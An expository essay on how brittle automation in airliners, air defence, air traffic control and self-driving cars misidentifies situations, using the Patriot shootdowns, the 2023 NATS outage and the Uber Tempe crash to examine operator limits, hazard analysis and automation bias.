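# Brittle software under operational stress and the limits of skilled operators

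## What brittle software is and what its operators are asked to do

Software does much of the routine work in airliners, nuclear power stations, air defence, air traffic control and, increasingly, road vehicles. Most of these systems still have a human operator, a person or crew who supervises the automation and has to step in when it fails. This assumes that the operator will notice the failure and prevent harm in time. Sometimes operators do, but in other cases they never had a realistic chance, and the fault lay in the unchecked assumption that they could.

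A supermarket self-checkout illustrates the main terms. Rigid software maps a fixed set of recognised situations to fixed responses and cannot revise either while running. If the weight in the bagging area matches the item just scanned, the till moves on; if not, it locks and turns on a light for the attendant. Software is brittle when it performs well inside the conditions it was designed for but fails abruptly just outside them, like a till that handles tins all day and jams at the first heavy cloth bag. Operational stress means real conditions harder than those the software was designed for (heavy load, time pressure, degraded equipment, unfamiliar events). For the till, this might be the Saturday before Christmas with half the scales out of adjustment. Misidentification occurs when software puts a situation or object in the wrong category and then acts, or fails to act, on that basis,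 as when the till registers the shopper's own bag as an unpaid item.

Rigidity alone does not always cause harm. Automation has a good record where engineers have described its surroundings well and keep them under control. *Some Challenges in the Design of Human-Automation Interaction for Safety-Critical Systems* (Feary and Roth, 2014) gives driverless trains, household robots and process control as examples. In *Resilience as Graceful Extensibility to Overcome Brittleness* (2018), David Woods, a systems-safety researcher at Ohio State University, describes brittleness as a rapid fall-off or collapse of performance once events push a system past the boundaries of what it can handle. He adds that these boundaries move, and that the people responsible for a system are easily overconfident about where they are.

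The metaphor comes from materials science, and Bush, Hershey and Vosburgh (1999), in *Brittle System Analysis*, carried it over quite literally. Hardness becomes the level of performance within tolerance and ductility the level of performance outside it, so that

brittleness = hardness / ductility.

One hypothetical system scores 99 inside its design conditions and 11 outside them, a ratio, or brittleness, of 9. Another scores 80 and 40, a brittleness of 2. A buyer who tests only inside the design conditions will choose the first system, and raising its 99 without changing the 11 makes it more brittle. *Developing a Quantitative Resiliency Approach* (2026) gives the same warning for reliability engineering: a highly reliable system may still be brittle under disturbances that nobody modelled. A long record without failures is therefore weak evidence of how a system will perform when conditions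 change.

### Three ways of failing

The software may simply stop. This is the easiest failure to notice, but the operator has to take over all the work at once, often in bad conditions. Operators at the Fukushima Dai-ichi nuclear plant were in much the same position on 11 March 2011, though the cause was an earthquake and tsunami rather than a software fault. They lost all electrical power across several units, and with it every means of monitoring or controlling key cooling functions. The written procedures did not apply. As Feary and Roth recount, the operators relied on their knowledge of the plant, made plans as they went, and used car batteries to run sensors and controllers. This helped to mitigate the accident, which they could no longer prevent.

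The software may also fail silently, carrying on with no alarm or message, so that the operator has to find the fault unprompted. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes how good control can cause this: the automation compensates for a fault and so "camouflages" it. For example, if a tank has a slow leak, a controller can hold the level steady by opening the inlet valve. As the leak grows, the valve opens wider and the level gauge stays where it was, so the operator sees nothing odd until the valve can open no further and the level drops.

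Bainbridge concluded that automatic systems should fail obviously, and that designers should not aim for gradual decline in computers, because it makes failures harder to spot. This conflicts with the materials-science account, in which gradual decline is the cure for brittleness. Both seem partly right. A system that degrades slowly gives operators more time, but they can use that time only if they know about the decline.

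Finally, the software may act forcefully on a wrong reading. The operator then has to recognise the error and also stop or reverse the software's action while the situation gets worse. On 25 February 2009, a Boeing 737-800 was approaching Amsterdam with a failed radar altimeter, the instrument that measures height above the ground, on the captain's side. The crew knew about the failure but did not realise how it would affect the autothrottle, which sets engine thrust and was receiving the false height. The autothrottle provided less thrust than the approach required, the aircraft stalled, and the attempted recovery failed. According to Feary and Roth, the autothrottle used the same indication for two different behaviours, and the crew would have expected to see it for the harmless one. The failure was therefore nearly silent as well as forceful, a combination that is especially hard for an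 operator to handle.

Such things can happen even when nothing is broken. Feary and Roth cite a Boeing report on 75 fatal accidents in the worldwide commercial jet fleet between 2003 and 2012. In most of them, no major component had failed and the aircraft's systems were working as designed.

### What stepping in consists of

"The operator will intervene" sounds like one act. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) breaks it into five, on the basis of an earlier NRC review of research on human cognition. In the NRC's *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Event and Condition Assessment (IDHEAS-ECA)*, the five are:

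- detection: noticing cues or gathering information;
- understanding: fitting the pieces together with what one already knows, so as to make sense of the situation;
- decisionmaking: selecting a strategy, weighing options, planning and changing the plan;
- action execution: carrying out the decision on some physical component or system;
- interteam coordination: working with other teams, for instance between a control room and staff out in the plant.

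A given task may call on only some of these, but failure at any one that it does call on is enough to fail the task. An operator who notices a fault at once, diagnoses it correctly and then reaches for a switch that does nothing has failed as surely as one who was looking the other way. (The NRC also builds a numerical method on the five functions, for estimating the human error probability, the chance that an operator fails at a defined task in a defined context.)

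People tend to leave coordination off the list of what operators are asked to do. On 1 July 2002 a Boeing 757 and a Tupolev 154 collided over the German town of Überlingen, near Lake Constance. An automatic collision-avoidance system had given one crew an instruction, and an air traffic controller gave them a different one almost immediately afterwards. The crew followed the controller, although the system's instruction was correct. Feary and Roth note that ten years later crews still sometimes chose the controller's instruction over the system's, and that the context justified some of those choices.

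Even an operator who does everything right can act too late. The time available runs from the first usable sign of trouble to the point after which no action can prevent the harm. The time required is how long the operator needs to notice, understand, decide and act, plus how long the action takes to work. Suppose a pump will seize 60 seconds after its temperature warning comes on. The operator takes 10 seconds to see the warning, 25 to work out what it means, 10 to choose a response and 5 to press the right button, and the cooling valve takes 20 seconds to open. That makes 70 seconds, so the pump seizes even though nobody made a mistake. In practice both times vary, because crews work at different speeds and events unfold differently. Analysts therefore estimate the probability that the time required exceeds the time available before the undesired consequences occur (Coles, Baweja and Jefferson,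 2024, *Use of Expert Elicitation Guidance to Inform a Small-Scale Knowledge Judgment Application*).

### Bainbridge's argument

The classic argument for doubting that a trained professional can do all this comes from Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London who wrote mainly about process plants, with examples from the flight deck. She starts from the designer's view that operators are unreliable and inefficient and should be removed from the system. The designer therefore automates whatever he can and leaves the operator he distrusts with the tasks he could not think how to automate. These tasks form an arbitrary collection, and the designer gives little thought to how to support them. His own mistakes also remain in the system and can be a major source of operating problems.

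The operator's remaining tasks are to watch the automation and take over from it. Taking over requires manual skill. An experienced process operator can move a plant to a new output level smoothly with few adjustments, while a beginner makes the output swing back and forth around the target. This skill fades without use, particularly the judgement of how much to adjust and when, so an expert who has only watched for a long time may have become a beginner again. Such an operator will also struggle to tell whether a gauge is swinging because of a fault in the plant or because of their own clumsy correction. Yet operators tend to take over when something is already wrong, which is when they need more skill than average and a lighter workload.

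Operators' knowledge also fades without use. They come to understand a plant by running it and seeing the results, and they don't retain classroom teaching without practice. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have. Operators also need to know what the process is currently doing. Manual operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for this. An operator who must take over suddenly has not had that time and acts on minimal information.

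Operators also struggle to monitor an automatic system. Citing vigilance experiments that Mackworth published in 1950, Bainbridge held that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. An alarm can replace continuous watching, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Requiring the operator to keep a log doesn't solve the problem, because people can write numbers down without taking them in. Checking the computer's decisions is harder still, and Bainbridge called it an impossible task. The computer has the job because it decides faster than a person and takes more into account, so no person can check in real time that it is following its rules correctly. The operator can judge only whether its decisions look acceptable, and if the plant installed the computer because human judgement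 was not good enough, it is unclear how far the operator's judgement can be trusted.

Automation takes away the easy, frequent part of the operator's job, which used to be practice for the rare, hard part that remains. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need human intervention, may need the greatest investment in training.

Bainbridge based this argument on the literature of her time rather than an experiment, and she did not reject all automation. She cited simulator work in which an autopilot improved control in a complex cockpit, and another study in which pilots reported more planning during aircraft emergencies with the autopilot on, presumably because it freed them to think. Later research broadly supports her argument. *Towards a Theory on Process Automation Effects* (Vu, Haase and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 52 papers from the journal *Human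 Factors* and found that people can come to rely on successful automation and lose their knowledge of the process, and then struggle to react when the automation fails. Because the review drew on a single journal and was written with office work in mind, it provides little evidence of how large the loss is in a cockpit or control room. Estimating that requires experiments that measure skill directly.

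Two years after Bainbridge, Woods, in *Cognitive Technologies*, raised a related worry about software that recommends decisions. The user carries the responsibility and may in principle overrule the machine. Woods argued that in practice there is a great danger that the user either always rejects its output or never overrules it, because the consequences of a mistaken override would be too serious. Filtering out the machine's bad answers also takes expertise, and he asked how people would keep that expertise if the machine did the work.

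### The reply from resilience engineering

Woods later contributed to the more hopeful view too, by developing resilience engineering from 2000–2003 as part of the response to several NASA accidents, according to his Ohio State University biography, *David Woods*. Woods's *The Discovery of Graceful Extensibility Reframes the Pursuit of Autonomy* gives the field's central observation that systems as designed are more brittle than their stakeholders realise, but fail less often than this would suggest because people in various roles adapt and fill the gaps. They can do so because they keep an ability that rigid software lacks, which Woods (2018) describes as re-assessing whether the plan fits the situation.

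Accident reports alone cannot show how often this happens, because a fault that an operator quietly catches seldom leads to one. But Woods and Bainbridge disagree less than they seem to. Woods credits only some people in some roles, and he warns of saturation, the point at which current demands have used up a system's capacity to respond, leaving none for the next event. Bainbridge ended by granting that people can be impressive problem solvers without time pressure, but are less effective under it. On either account, the outcome depends more on the circumstances in which the failure reaches the operator than on whether operators are good or bad in general.

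The useful question is whether this operator, with this display, these controls and this much time, could have prevented the harm. An analyst first finds the situations that the software will misidentify, then checks whether the operator can tell that the software is wrong, has enough time to respond, and has a control within reach that prevents the harm. The analyst considers what skill and training can add only after these checks, because an expert with no warning, no time or no working control is in the same position as a novice. The analyst also considers what happens when many failures reach few operators at once, then estimates the probability of success and tests the estimate. If the probability is too low, the designers have to choose what the system should do without the operator. It could, for example, enter a safe state, which is a condition it can hold without causing harm while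 people work out what to do.

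## Finding the situations that the software will misidentify

Misidentification has five common sources, which a household burglar alarm can illustrate. Designers may fix a threshold or category in advance. For example, an alarm that ignores anything under 20 kilograms, so that cats don't set it off, will also ignore a small child. The software may rely on a single sensor and mistake a spider on the lens for an intruder. It may use stale data, such as a list of permitted keys that still includes last year's lodger. It may receive an input unlike any in its design or training, such as a helium balloon drifting across the hall. Finally, every input may be correct but in a context that nobody modelled, as when the alarm calls the police because the owner has lost her keys and climbed in through her own window.

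More expensive systems have the same weaknesses. In the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, a faulty sensor gave a wrong climb angle to software that then forced the nose down (Hora de Carvalho, 2024, *Evaluating Front-end & Back-end of Human Automation Interaction Applications*). Stale data are a standing concern in air traffic control. The computer that serves UK controllers holds flight data for the next four hours, and if updates stop, the data become less accurate as aircraft change speed, route and level. A stale record looks just like a fresh one, so nobody can detect the problem from the record alone.

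To find such cases in advance, an analyst compares the conditions the software assumes with the conditions in which it will operate. In Iraq in 2003, the two differed greatly.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot is a US Army air-defence system. Its radar tracks objects and its computer assigns each one to a class, such as aircraft or ballistic missile. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if the crew authorises it, and in automatic mode it fires unless the crew stops it. During the invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people.

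In the early hours of 23 March 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado had just begun descending to its base in Kuwait. A Patriot crew watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles saw it displayed as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, coming straight at them. The battery sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) signal, which a friendly aircraft should answer automatically, and received no reply. The crew had about one minute to decide, and they fired, killing both men in the Tornado.

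The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) explains how a computer misidentified an aircraft as a missile. The computer identified hostile missiles by their flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of an IFF reply. Its criteria for anti-radiation missiles were very broad because they covered the many types available worldwide, and the Tornado met them as it descended to land. The RAF's board of inquiry thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq.

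The crew had little other information. The Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely a lost power supply, and the cockpit gave no warning. Coalition aircraft also used a simpler, unencrypted IFF mode, but the battery did not have the codes for it. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could not see the wider air picture. The board also judged that if the crew had held fire, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

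In the other shootdown, the battery fired at a ballistic missile that did not exist. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) attributes the false track to radar interference. Hawley is an Army psychologist with more than 35 years' experience of air and missile defence, and his paper is a personal account rather than an official finding. He writes that after the loss of the Tornado, batteries kept their launchers on standby so that someone could check a track again before anything fired. When the false track appeared, an officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to ready, intending only to prepare them. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor's own seeker found no ballistic missile and locked on to a US Navy F/A-18.

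Hawley traces the problem to the automatic mode's control logic, which came from Safeguard. That early-1970s system was built to intercept nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where almost any mistake was better than letting one through. Patriot works at much lower altitudes, among friendly aircraft and ambiguous tracks. Hawley's early studies, before the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, supported the view that its algorithms were too "brittle" for automatic use against ordinary air threats. He adds that operational tests before 2003 had already produced some of the same kinds of incident.

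Hawley mainly blames the Army, for trusting the system naively and training its crews too little. *Machine Failing* (2024) instead attributes the malfunction to a disconnect between Army users and software contractors during development, and argues that a better organisational culture in the Army could not have prevented it. This disagreement matters more for later remedies than for finding the situations that the software will misidentify. On both accounts, people who knew how crews would use Patriot had too little influence on the assumptions built into its software.

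### Searching by component and by command

The official explanations of the Tornado's loss differ too. According to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), US Central Command said that Patriot misidentified the aircraft because of a failure in its transponder, the device that answers IFF signals. The RAF board counted the transponder as one of eight contributory factors, along with the classification criteria, crew training and the routes assigned to aircraft. The two main procedures for finding hazards before an accident differ in a similar way.

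Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) starts from a list of components. For each one, analysts write down how it could fail, how that would affect the system and how anyone would notice. In many versions, they also score each failure's severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection from 1 to 10, then rank the failures by the product of the three scores. An entry for the Tornado's transponder might read: "power lost; aircraft does not answer IFF; no cockpit warning; friendly forces may fire." After the accident, the head of RAF Strike Command recommended modifying the Tornado so that the cockpit warning came on in every failure mode. FMEA is good at producing this kind of fix.

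The classification software is harder to describe in an FMEA because it did not fail. It compared a flight profile with its criteria, found a match and displayed the corresponding symbol. An analyst could enter "wrong classification" as a failure mode, but a list of broken parts would not help them work out when a correct comparison gives a wrong answer. FMEA also usually considers components one at a time. In Kuwait, the crew fired only because of the combination of broad criteria, a silent transponder, missing codes and a missing data link.

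Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), developed system-theoretic process analysis (STPA) to find hazards of this kind. It treats safety as a problem of control. A controller, which may be a person or a computer, sends commands to a process and receives feedback from it. The controller chooses commands using a model of the process, such as "that track is a missile", and accidents tend to happen when the model no longer matches reality. STPA has four steps:

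- Analysts name the losses they want to prevent and the hazardous states that could lead to them.
- They draw the control structure, showing who or what commands what and which feedback returns.
- They take each command and ask when it would be unsafe to give it, to withhold it, to give it too early or too late, or to stop it too soon or continue it too long.
- They ask what could lead a controller to do each of these unsafe things.

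McCarthy (2013), in *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention*, an MIT thesis supervised by Leveson, applied a sister method for investigating past accidents to the Tornado. His findings provide the material for a short STPA row:

| Command | Unsafe when | How it could happen | Requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch at a track | The track is a friendly aircraft descending to its base | The descent matches the missile criteria, IFF brings no reply and the crew has no other source of identification | Crews must have another way to identify aircraft if IFF fails |

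The "unsafe when" column lists no broken part. The row would still matter if the transponder were healthy, since a battery without the right codes could still fail to identify the aircraft. Conversely, it would be unsafe *not* to launch when the track really is an anti-radiation missile. Analysts who consider both cases can see that any extra delay to protect friendly aircraft also exposes the battery to attack.

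This example does not prove that STPA would have revealed the hazard beforehand, because McCarthy wrote ten years after the accident and drew on the official findings. STPA can prompt analysts to ask when a launch would be unsafe, but they still have to think of an aircraft coming in to land. It also does not produce the probabilities a commander needs when a precaution protects aircraft but puts the battery at greater risk. It makes sense to use FMEA for sensors, power supplies and warnings, and STPA for the commands that depend on them.

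### How much a "hostile" label is worth

Once analysts know that the software can mistake a friend for an enemy, they need to work out how much an operator should trust a "hostile" label. That depends on both the classifier's accuracy and the share of objects that are hostile.

Suppose that 1 radar track in 200 is hostile, and that a classifier catches 99% of hostile tracks and mislabels 1% of friendly ones. Out of 20,000 tracks, 100 are hostile and 19,900 are friendly. The classifier correctly labels 99 tracks hostile, but also puts that label on 199 friendly ones. Only 99 of its 298 "hostile" labels are right, or about 33%. In general,

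share of hostile labels that are right = pc / (pc + (1 − p)m),

where p is the proportion of tracks that are hostile, c the proportion of hostile tracks caught and m the proportion of friendly tracks mislabelled.

Catching every hostile track would barely help, since only 100 of 299 "hostile" labels would then be right. Cutting the mislabelling rate from 1% to 0.1% would raise the share that are right to about 83%. The proportion of tracks that are hostile makes the largest difference. In a massed attack where half of all tracks are hostile, the original classifier's "hostile" labels are right 99% of the time. A crew can therefore be right to trust the software in the battle it was designed for, even though about two out of three of its "hostile" labels would be wrong on a quieter day.

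Something like this happened to Patriot. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, found that the system's largely automatic operation and its crews' training to trust the software suited heavy missile attacks. In Iraq, however, Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles in 30 days, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. The board put the ratio at 4,000 friendly objects to each enemy one. At that ratio, the classifier in the example would be right about 2% of the time.

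Patriot did far better than this. Hawley counts 11 engagements, two of them against friendly aircraft, or roughly one mistaken engagement for every 20,000 sorties. Although that rate is very low, 18% of the engagements were mistakes. These figures cover only missiles fired, so they don't show how many wrong labels crews caught before firing. The Defense Science Board estimated that Patriot units could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, enough for even a very unlikely failure to occur.

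A second check can improve the odds only if it adds new evidence. The IFF challenge added less than it seemed to. The computer already used the lack of a reply to help identify hostile missiles, so a crew who took the silence as confirmation would have been counting the same evidence twice. IFF was also known to be unreliable. The Defense Science Board said that IFF's encrypted mode had performed poorly in many exercises, and it was puzzled that nobody had mustered the resolve to fix the problem.

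### The UK air traffic failure of 28 August 2023

On 28 August 2023, the software that processes flight plans for UK airspace received a valid plan for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris. About 20 seconds later, both the primary system and its backup had shut down. The Civil Aviation Authority's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc’s Flight Planning System Failure* (2024) reconstructs what happened.

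A flight plan lists waypoints, named positions along the route. Eurocontrol, the organisation that distributes plans to European countries, had converted this one to a standard format and added extra waypoints. The UK software then had to find the part of the route that crossed UK airspace. It found the entry point and searched for an exit point that also appeared in the airline's original plan. It rejected two candidates because only Eurocontrol's version contained them. The next was DVL, the code for Deauville in northern France. DVL appeared in the original plan, but there it meant Devil's Lake in North Dakota.

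The flight now seemed to leave UK airspace long before entering it. The software treated this as a sign of corrupt data and disconnected itself, as designed, so that nothing false could reach the controllers. The backup took over, processed the same plan in the same way and disconnected too.

After confusing two places that shared a code, the software also misidentified the scale of the problem. It had no way to tell whether the trouble lay in one flight plan or in many, so it responded to a single awkward message as though all the incoming data might be unsafe. The message stayed at the front of the queue because the software never confirmed that it had finished processing it. Each time engineers reconnected the system, the queue sent the same plan again and the software shut down again. The engineers needed the manufacturer's help to find the cause and move the message out of the way.

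Staff could still enter flight data by hand, but only about 60 plans an hour, compared with the usual 700 to 800 in busy periods. No safety incidents were reported as a direct result. The disruption affected more than 700,000 passengers and others, and the review estimated the total cost at around £75 million to £100 million.

The two systems had separate power supplies, data feeds and equipment rooms. An FMEA of the hardware would rightly have counted this as good protection. NATS, which runs the service, and the manufacturer both said the backup existed mainly to cover hardware and interface failures. But both machines ran the same software, so an input that stopped one would stop the other, which engineers call a common-mode failure. NATS uses different software in the two halves of its most safety-critical systems, such as radar, but told the review that cost is the main obstacle to doing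 so more widely.

NATS had anticipated this situation, and its design document required the software to handle duplicate waypoint codes. The manufacturer, Frequentis Comsoft, acknowledged that it had missed the necessary logic during coding, which had turned out to be more complex than expected. That logic would have prevented the failure. Every machine ran as built, but the software did not meet its specification, and testing did not catch the omission.

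NATS and the manufacturer argued that testing could not reasonably have revealed the problem because the combination of events was unique, and NATS pointed out that the software had successfully processed more than 15 million plans. The review would have expected the manufacturer to test the specified function and NATS to check it on delivery. The review has the better case because, although nobody could have predicted this particular flight, more than 3,000 waypoints worldwide share a code with another, and a tester checking the duplicate-code requirement could have deliberately built an awkward plan. The 15 million successful plans were no substitute for such a test, since none of them contained this combination.

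When the government announced the review's publication, Haigh (2024) told Parliament in *CAA publication of independent report into NATS technical failure* that the same set of circumstances was unlikely ever to recur. That may well be true, but it is more useful to ask how many other checks appear in a specification but not in the code.

### The Uber test car in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car under computer control struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A human operator sat behind the wheel. The sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was travelling at about 44 miles per hour. In its 2019 report on the collision, the US National Transportation Safety Board set out how the software classified her:

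| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted movement or response |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unidentified object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unidentified object by turns | Stationary, or moving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary, then moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unidentified object | Stationary and partly in the car's path |
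| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; a one-second hold on emergency action begins |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | The hold ends, an alert sounds and the car begins to slow |

The software never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian because it could assign that category only to someone near a crosswalk, and she was not near one. Its designers had not accounted for people crossing roads away from crosswalks, although people do so every day.

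The software also used the labels to predict movement, so the changing labels caused further errors. The sensors kept detecting the woman, but each time her label changed, the software discarded her earlier positions and began again, as if a new object had appeared. Those positions would have shown her moving steadily across the road towards the car's lane. Without them, the software predicted either that she would stay where she was or that she would travel along the lane like ordinary traffic.

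Uber added the one-second hold because the test software often detected emergencies where none existed, and the company did not want the car to brake or swerve violently for each of them. This is another instance of the base-rate problem, because a delay that seems reasonable when most alarms are false also delays the response to a real one. Uber later removed the hold and modified the software to use an object's earlier positions even when its classification changed.

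The Tempe software is therefore out of date, and is weak evidence of how well current cars recognise pedestrians. *Why Autonomous Vehicles Are Not Ready Yet* (Dong, Cappuccio and colleagues, 2023), a review whose current version covers work up to 2024, found that self-driving cars seemed able to handle standard traffic with satisfactory safety, but that unexpected failures still caused accidents. Many newer vision models learn from images paired with text, so they can compare an object with almost any written description instead of choosing from a short list. Such a system could in principle have a description for a person walking a bicycle across a dark road, but it would still need to detect when none of its descriptions fitted.

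### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Software that learns from examples will usually assign even a very strange input to one of the categories it knows. One remedy is to put an anomaly detector in front of the classifier to score how strange each input is. If the score reaches a threshold, the system raises an alarm. Otherwise, it passes the input to the classifier. Dietterich (2021), in *(Some) Steps Toward Trustworthy Machine Learning*, explains why the threshold is hard to set.

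Designers can easily control false alarms by setting the threshold from familiar examples. If they will accept alarms on 5% of familiar inputs, they set it at the score that 95% of the examples fall below. Controlling missed alarms would require the scores of unfamiliar inputs, but designers have no labelled examples of these because they do not know in advance what the inputs will be.

Dietterich and his colleagues found a partial way round this using ordinary unlabelled data, such as a week of recordings from the road, that contain some unfamiliar objects. If a fraction α of the recordings is unfamiliar, then for any threshold

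F_unfamiliar = (F_mixed − (1 − α)F_familiar) / α,

where each F is the proportion of that group scoring below the threshold. Suppose that α is 10%, that 95% of familiar inputs score below the threshold and that 86% of the mixed recordings do. The formula gives (0.86 − 0.9 × 0.95) / 0.1 = 0.05, so the detector would miss 5% of unfamiliar inputs.

The estimate is sensitive to small errors because the formula divides by α. If the true figure for the mixed recordings were 86.5% instead of 86%, the detector would miss 10% of unfamiliar inputs instead of 5%. This sensitivity increases as unfamiliar inputs become rarer. The amount of data needed for a given guarantee grows with 1/α², so if unfamiliar inputs were ten times rarer, the same guarantee would require roughly a hundred times as much data. The guarantee also assumes that future unfamiliar inputs will resemble those already in the recordings,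 an assumption that is least likely to hold for the most important ones.

Dietterich's method starts from a good anomaly detector, but more recent work questions how easily designers can obtain one. Li, Lu, Kirichenko and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, examined the popular approach of using a classifier's own uncertainty or internal features to detect unfamiliar inputs. Such a classifier has learned to tell its known categories apart, which is different from learning to recognise inputs that belong to none of them. One trained on cats and dogs might confidently call an aeroplane a cat if the picture contains features that distinguish cats from dogs. Larger models and more training data did not remove this mismatch. The criticism applies to detectors built from classifiers trained only on known categories, and does not rule out other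 designs.

Even a good detector will raise mostly false alarms when unfamiliar inputs are rare, as with the radar tracks. Suppose that 1 input in 1,000 is unfamiliar, and that the detector catches 95% of these but also raises false alarms on 5% of familiar inputs. Fewer than 2% of its alarms will be genuine. Designers could raise the alarm threshold to reduce false alarms, but the detector would then miss more unfamiliar inputs. They could also have the software abstain from classifying the input or hand it to a person, who would then have to work out what was wrong with little help. In 2021 Dietterich gave AI systems a B for detecting anomalies and a D for explaining them.

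## Checking whether the operator can tell that the software is wrong

To catch a misidentification, an operator needs evidence that does not depend on the software's interpretation of the situation. Suppose a car's fuel gauge has stuck at half full. The range display still shows 250 miles and the low-fuel lamp stays dark, but neither gives the driver new information, because both depend on the same float in the tank. The mileage since the last fill-up comes from the wheels, so if it stands at 480 miles, the driver has good reason to doubt the gauge.

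An analyst can apply this test by listing everything the operator can see or hear and tracing each item to its source. The analyst then removes anything that depends on the software's classification or on the sensor that misled it. For each remaining item, the analyst asks whether it would look or sound different if the software were wrong, whether the operator would notice the difference during ordinary work, and whether the operator would know if the item had stopped working.

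It is easy to forget to ask whether the operator would know, and the radar example from earlier shows why it matters. Of the 298 tracks labelled "hostile" there, 199 were friendly. Suppose the crew now sends each track an IFF challenge, which 90% of friendly aircraft answer and no enemy does. That leaves 99 hostile tracks and about 20 friendly ones silent, so a silent track is hostile about 83% of the time. In general,

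odds after the check = odds before × (chance of silence if hostile / chance of silence if friendly).

With working equipment, the fraction in brackets is 1 / 0.1, or 10. If the crew's IFF receiver has failed, every track is silent, so the fraction is 1 / 1 and the chance that a labelled track is hostile stays at 33%. A crew who don't know about the failure would still put it at 83%. They would be better off with no IFF, because then they would know that they had not checked.

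### Displays that repeat the mistake

Most displays show the software's conclusion and leave out much of what the sensors received, because nobody could interpret hundreds of raw radar returns at once. But this makes a wrong conclusion look the same as a right one. The Patriot crew in Kuwait saw the Tornado as a missile symbol, and looking again would have shown them the same symbol. A colleague at a second console provides no independent check if both consoles use the same classification.

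Displays can also mislead operators about what the automation is doing. A mode is a setting that changes how a system behaves, and often what its controls and numbers mean. Mode confusion occurs when the operator believes the system is in one mode but it is in another. On 20 January 1992, an Air Inter Airbus A320 descending towards Strasbourg hit a mountain, killing 87 of the 96 people on board. Its pilots used the same knob to set either an angle of descent or a rate of descent. The display showed an angle of 3.3 degrees as "-3.3" and a rate of 3,300 feet per minute, roughly four times what the crew needed, as "-33". French investigators could not establish for certain what had happened, but they thought the crew had probably dialled in the angle while the aircraft was in rate mode. Airbus later changed the display to show all four digits of the rate.

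The Strasbourg crew did have independent evidence, because other instruments showed how fast they were descending, but they were busy lining the aircraft up with the runway. *Pilots' Monitoring Strategies and Performance on Automated Flight Decks* (Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens, 2007) tracked the eyes of 20 Boeing 747-400 pilots during a simulated flight of about an hour. The pilots watched speed, height and heading far more than the indications of the automation's mode. They often failed to check that a mode they had selected had engaged, or to notice when the automation changed mode by itself. Some looked at the indication without working out what it implied for the aircraft. When the aircraft then does something the pilot did not expect, the pilot has to work out why while flying it, which researchers call an automation surprise.

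Sometimes the indication an operator needs is missing. The nose-down software on the Boeing 737 MAX used only one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors at a time. Boeing intended an alert to appear whenever the two disagreed, which would have given crews the independent evidence they needed. But the display software enabled the alert only on aircraft with an optional gauge that most airlines had not bought, so it did not work on most of the fleet.

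### Automation bias in students and experts

Even a good independent indication helps only if the operator checks and believes it. Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's output without checking it enough against other evidence. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999), 80 students did a simulated flight task that included watching a set of gauges. Half of them had a computer aid that announced events and recommended responses. The researchers told these students that the aid was very reliable but not perfect, and that the gauges were always right.

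When the aid failed to announce an event, students who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students who had only the gauges. Researchers call these misses omission errors. When the aid recommended something that the gauges contradicted, students followed it about 65% of the time, which is a commission error. Many students made these errors even though they had independent evidence to check the aid against.

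Professional pilots did little better than students. In *Automation Bias: Decision Making and Performance in High-Tech Cockpits* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues put 25 professional pilots in a simulator and found that they missed about 55% of the automation failures that no message announced. The pilots who received a false engine-fire message, with no other sign of fire, shut the engine down. That choice was defensible, because an airliner flies safely on one engine and an ignored fire can destroy it. Their false memories are harder to excuse, since about two-thirds recalled at least one supporting sign of fire that the simulator had never shown them.

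Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed this research in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* and concluded that automation bias affects beginners and experts, individuals and teams, and that training or instructions could not prevent it. They treated it as largely a matter of attention, since people check automation too little mainly when other tasks compete for their time. In a 1993 experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, participants performed a tracking task and managed fuel while an automated system monitored the engines. They caught about 33% of the system's failures when its reliability was constant and about 82% when it varied. When they had no other tasks, they caught nearly all of the failures.

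Some of this may not be bias. Neville Moray, a psychologist who studied how operators sample their instruments, argued that someone who seldom checks a source that is seldom wrong may be dividing their attention sensibly, and will still miss the occasional failure. To show complacency, an experimenter has to show that the person checked less often than the best strategy would require, which seems a fair standard, but few of the experiments meet it. The distinction matters little for judging whether an operator will catch a misidentification, because a miss does the same damage either way.

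Later experiments suggest that expertise gives partial protection against bad advice from software. Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. When the suggestion was right, all the radiologists rated about 80% of the images correctly. When it was wrong, the figure fell to 20% for the inexperienced and 46% for the very experienced.

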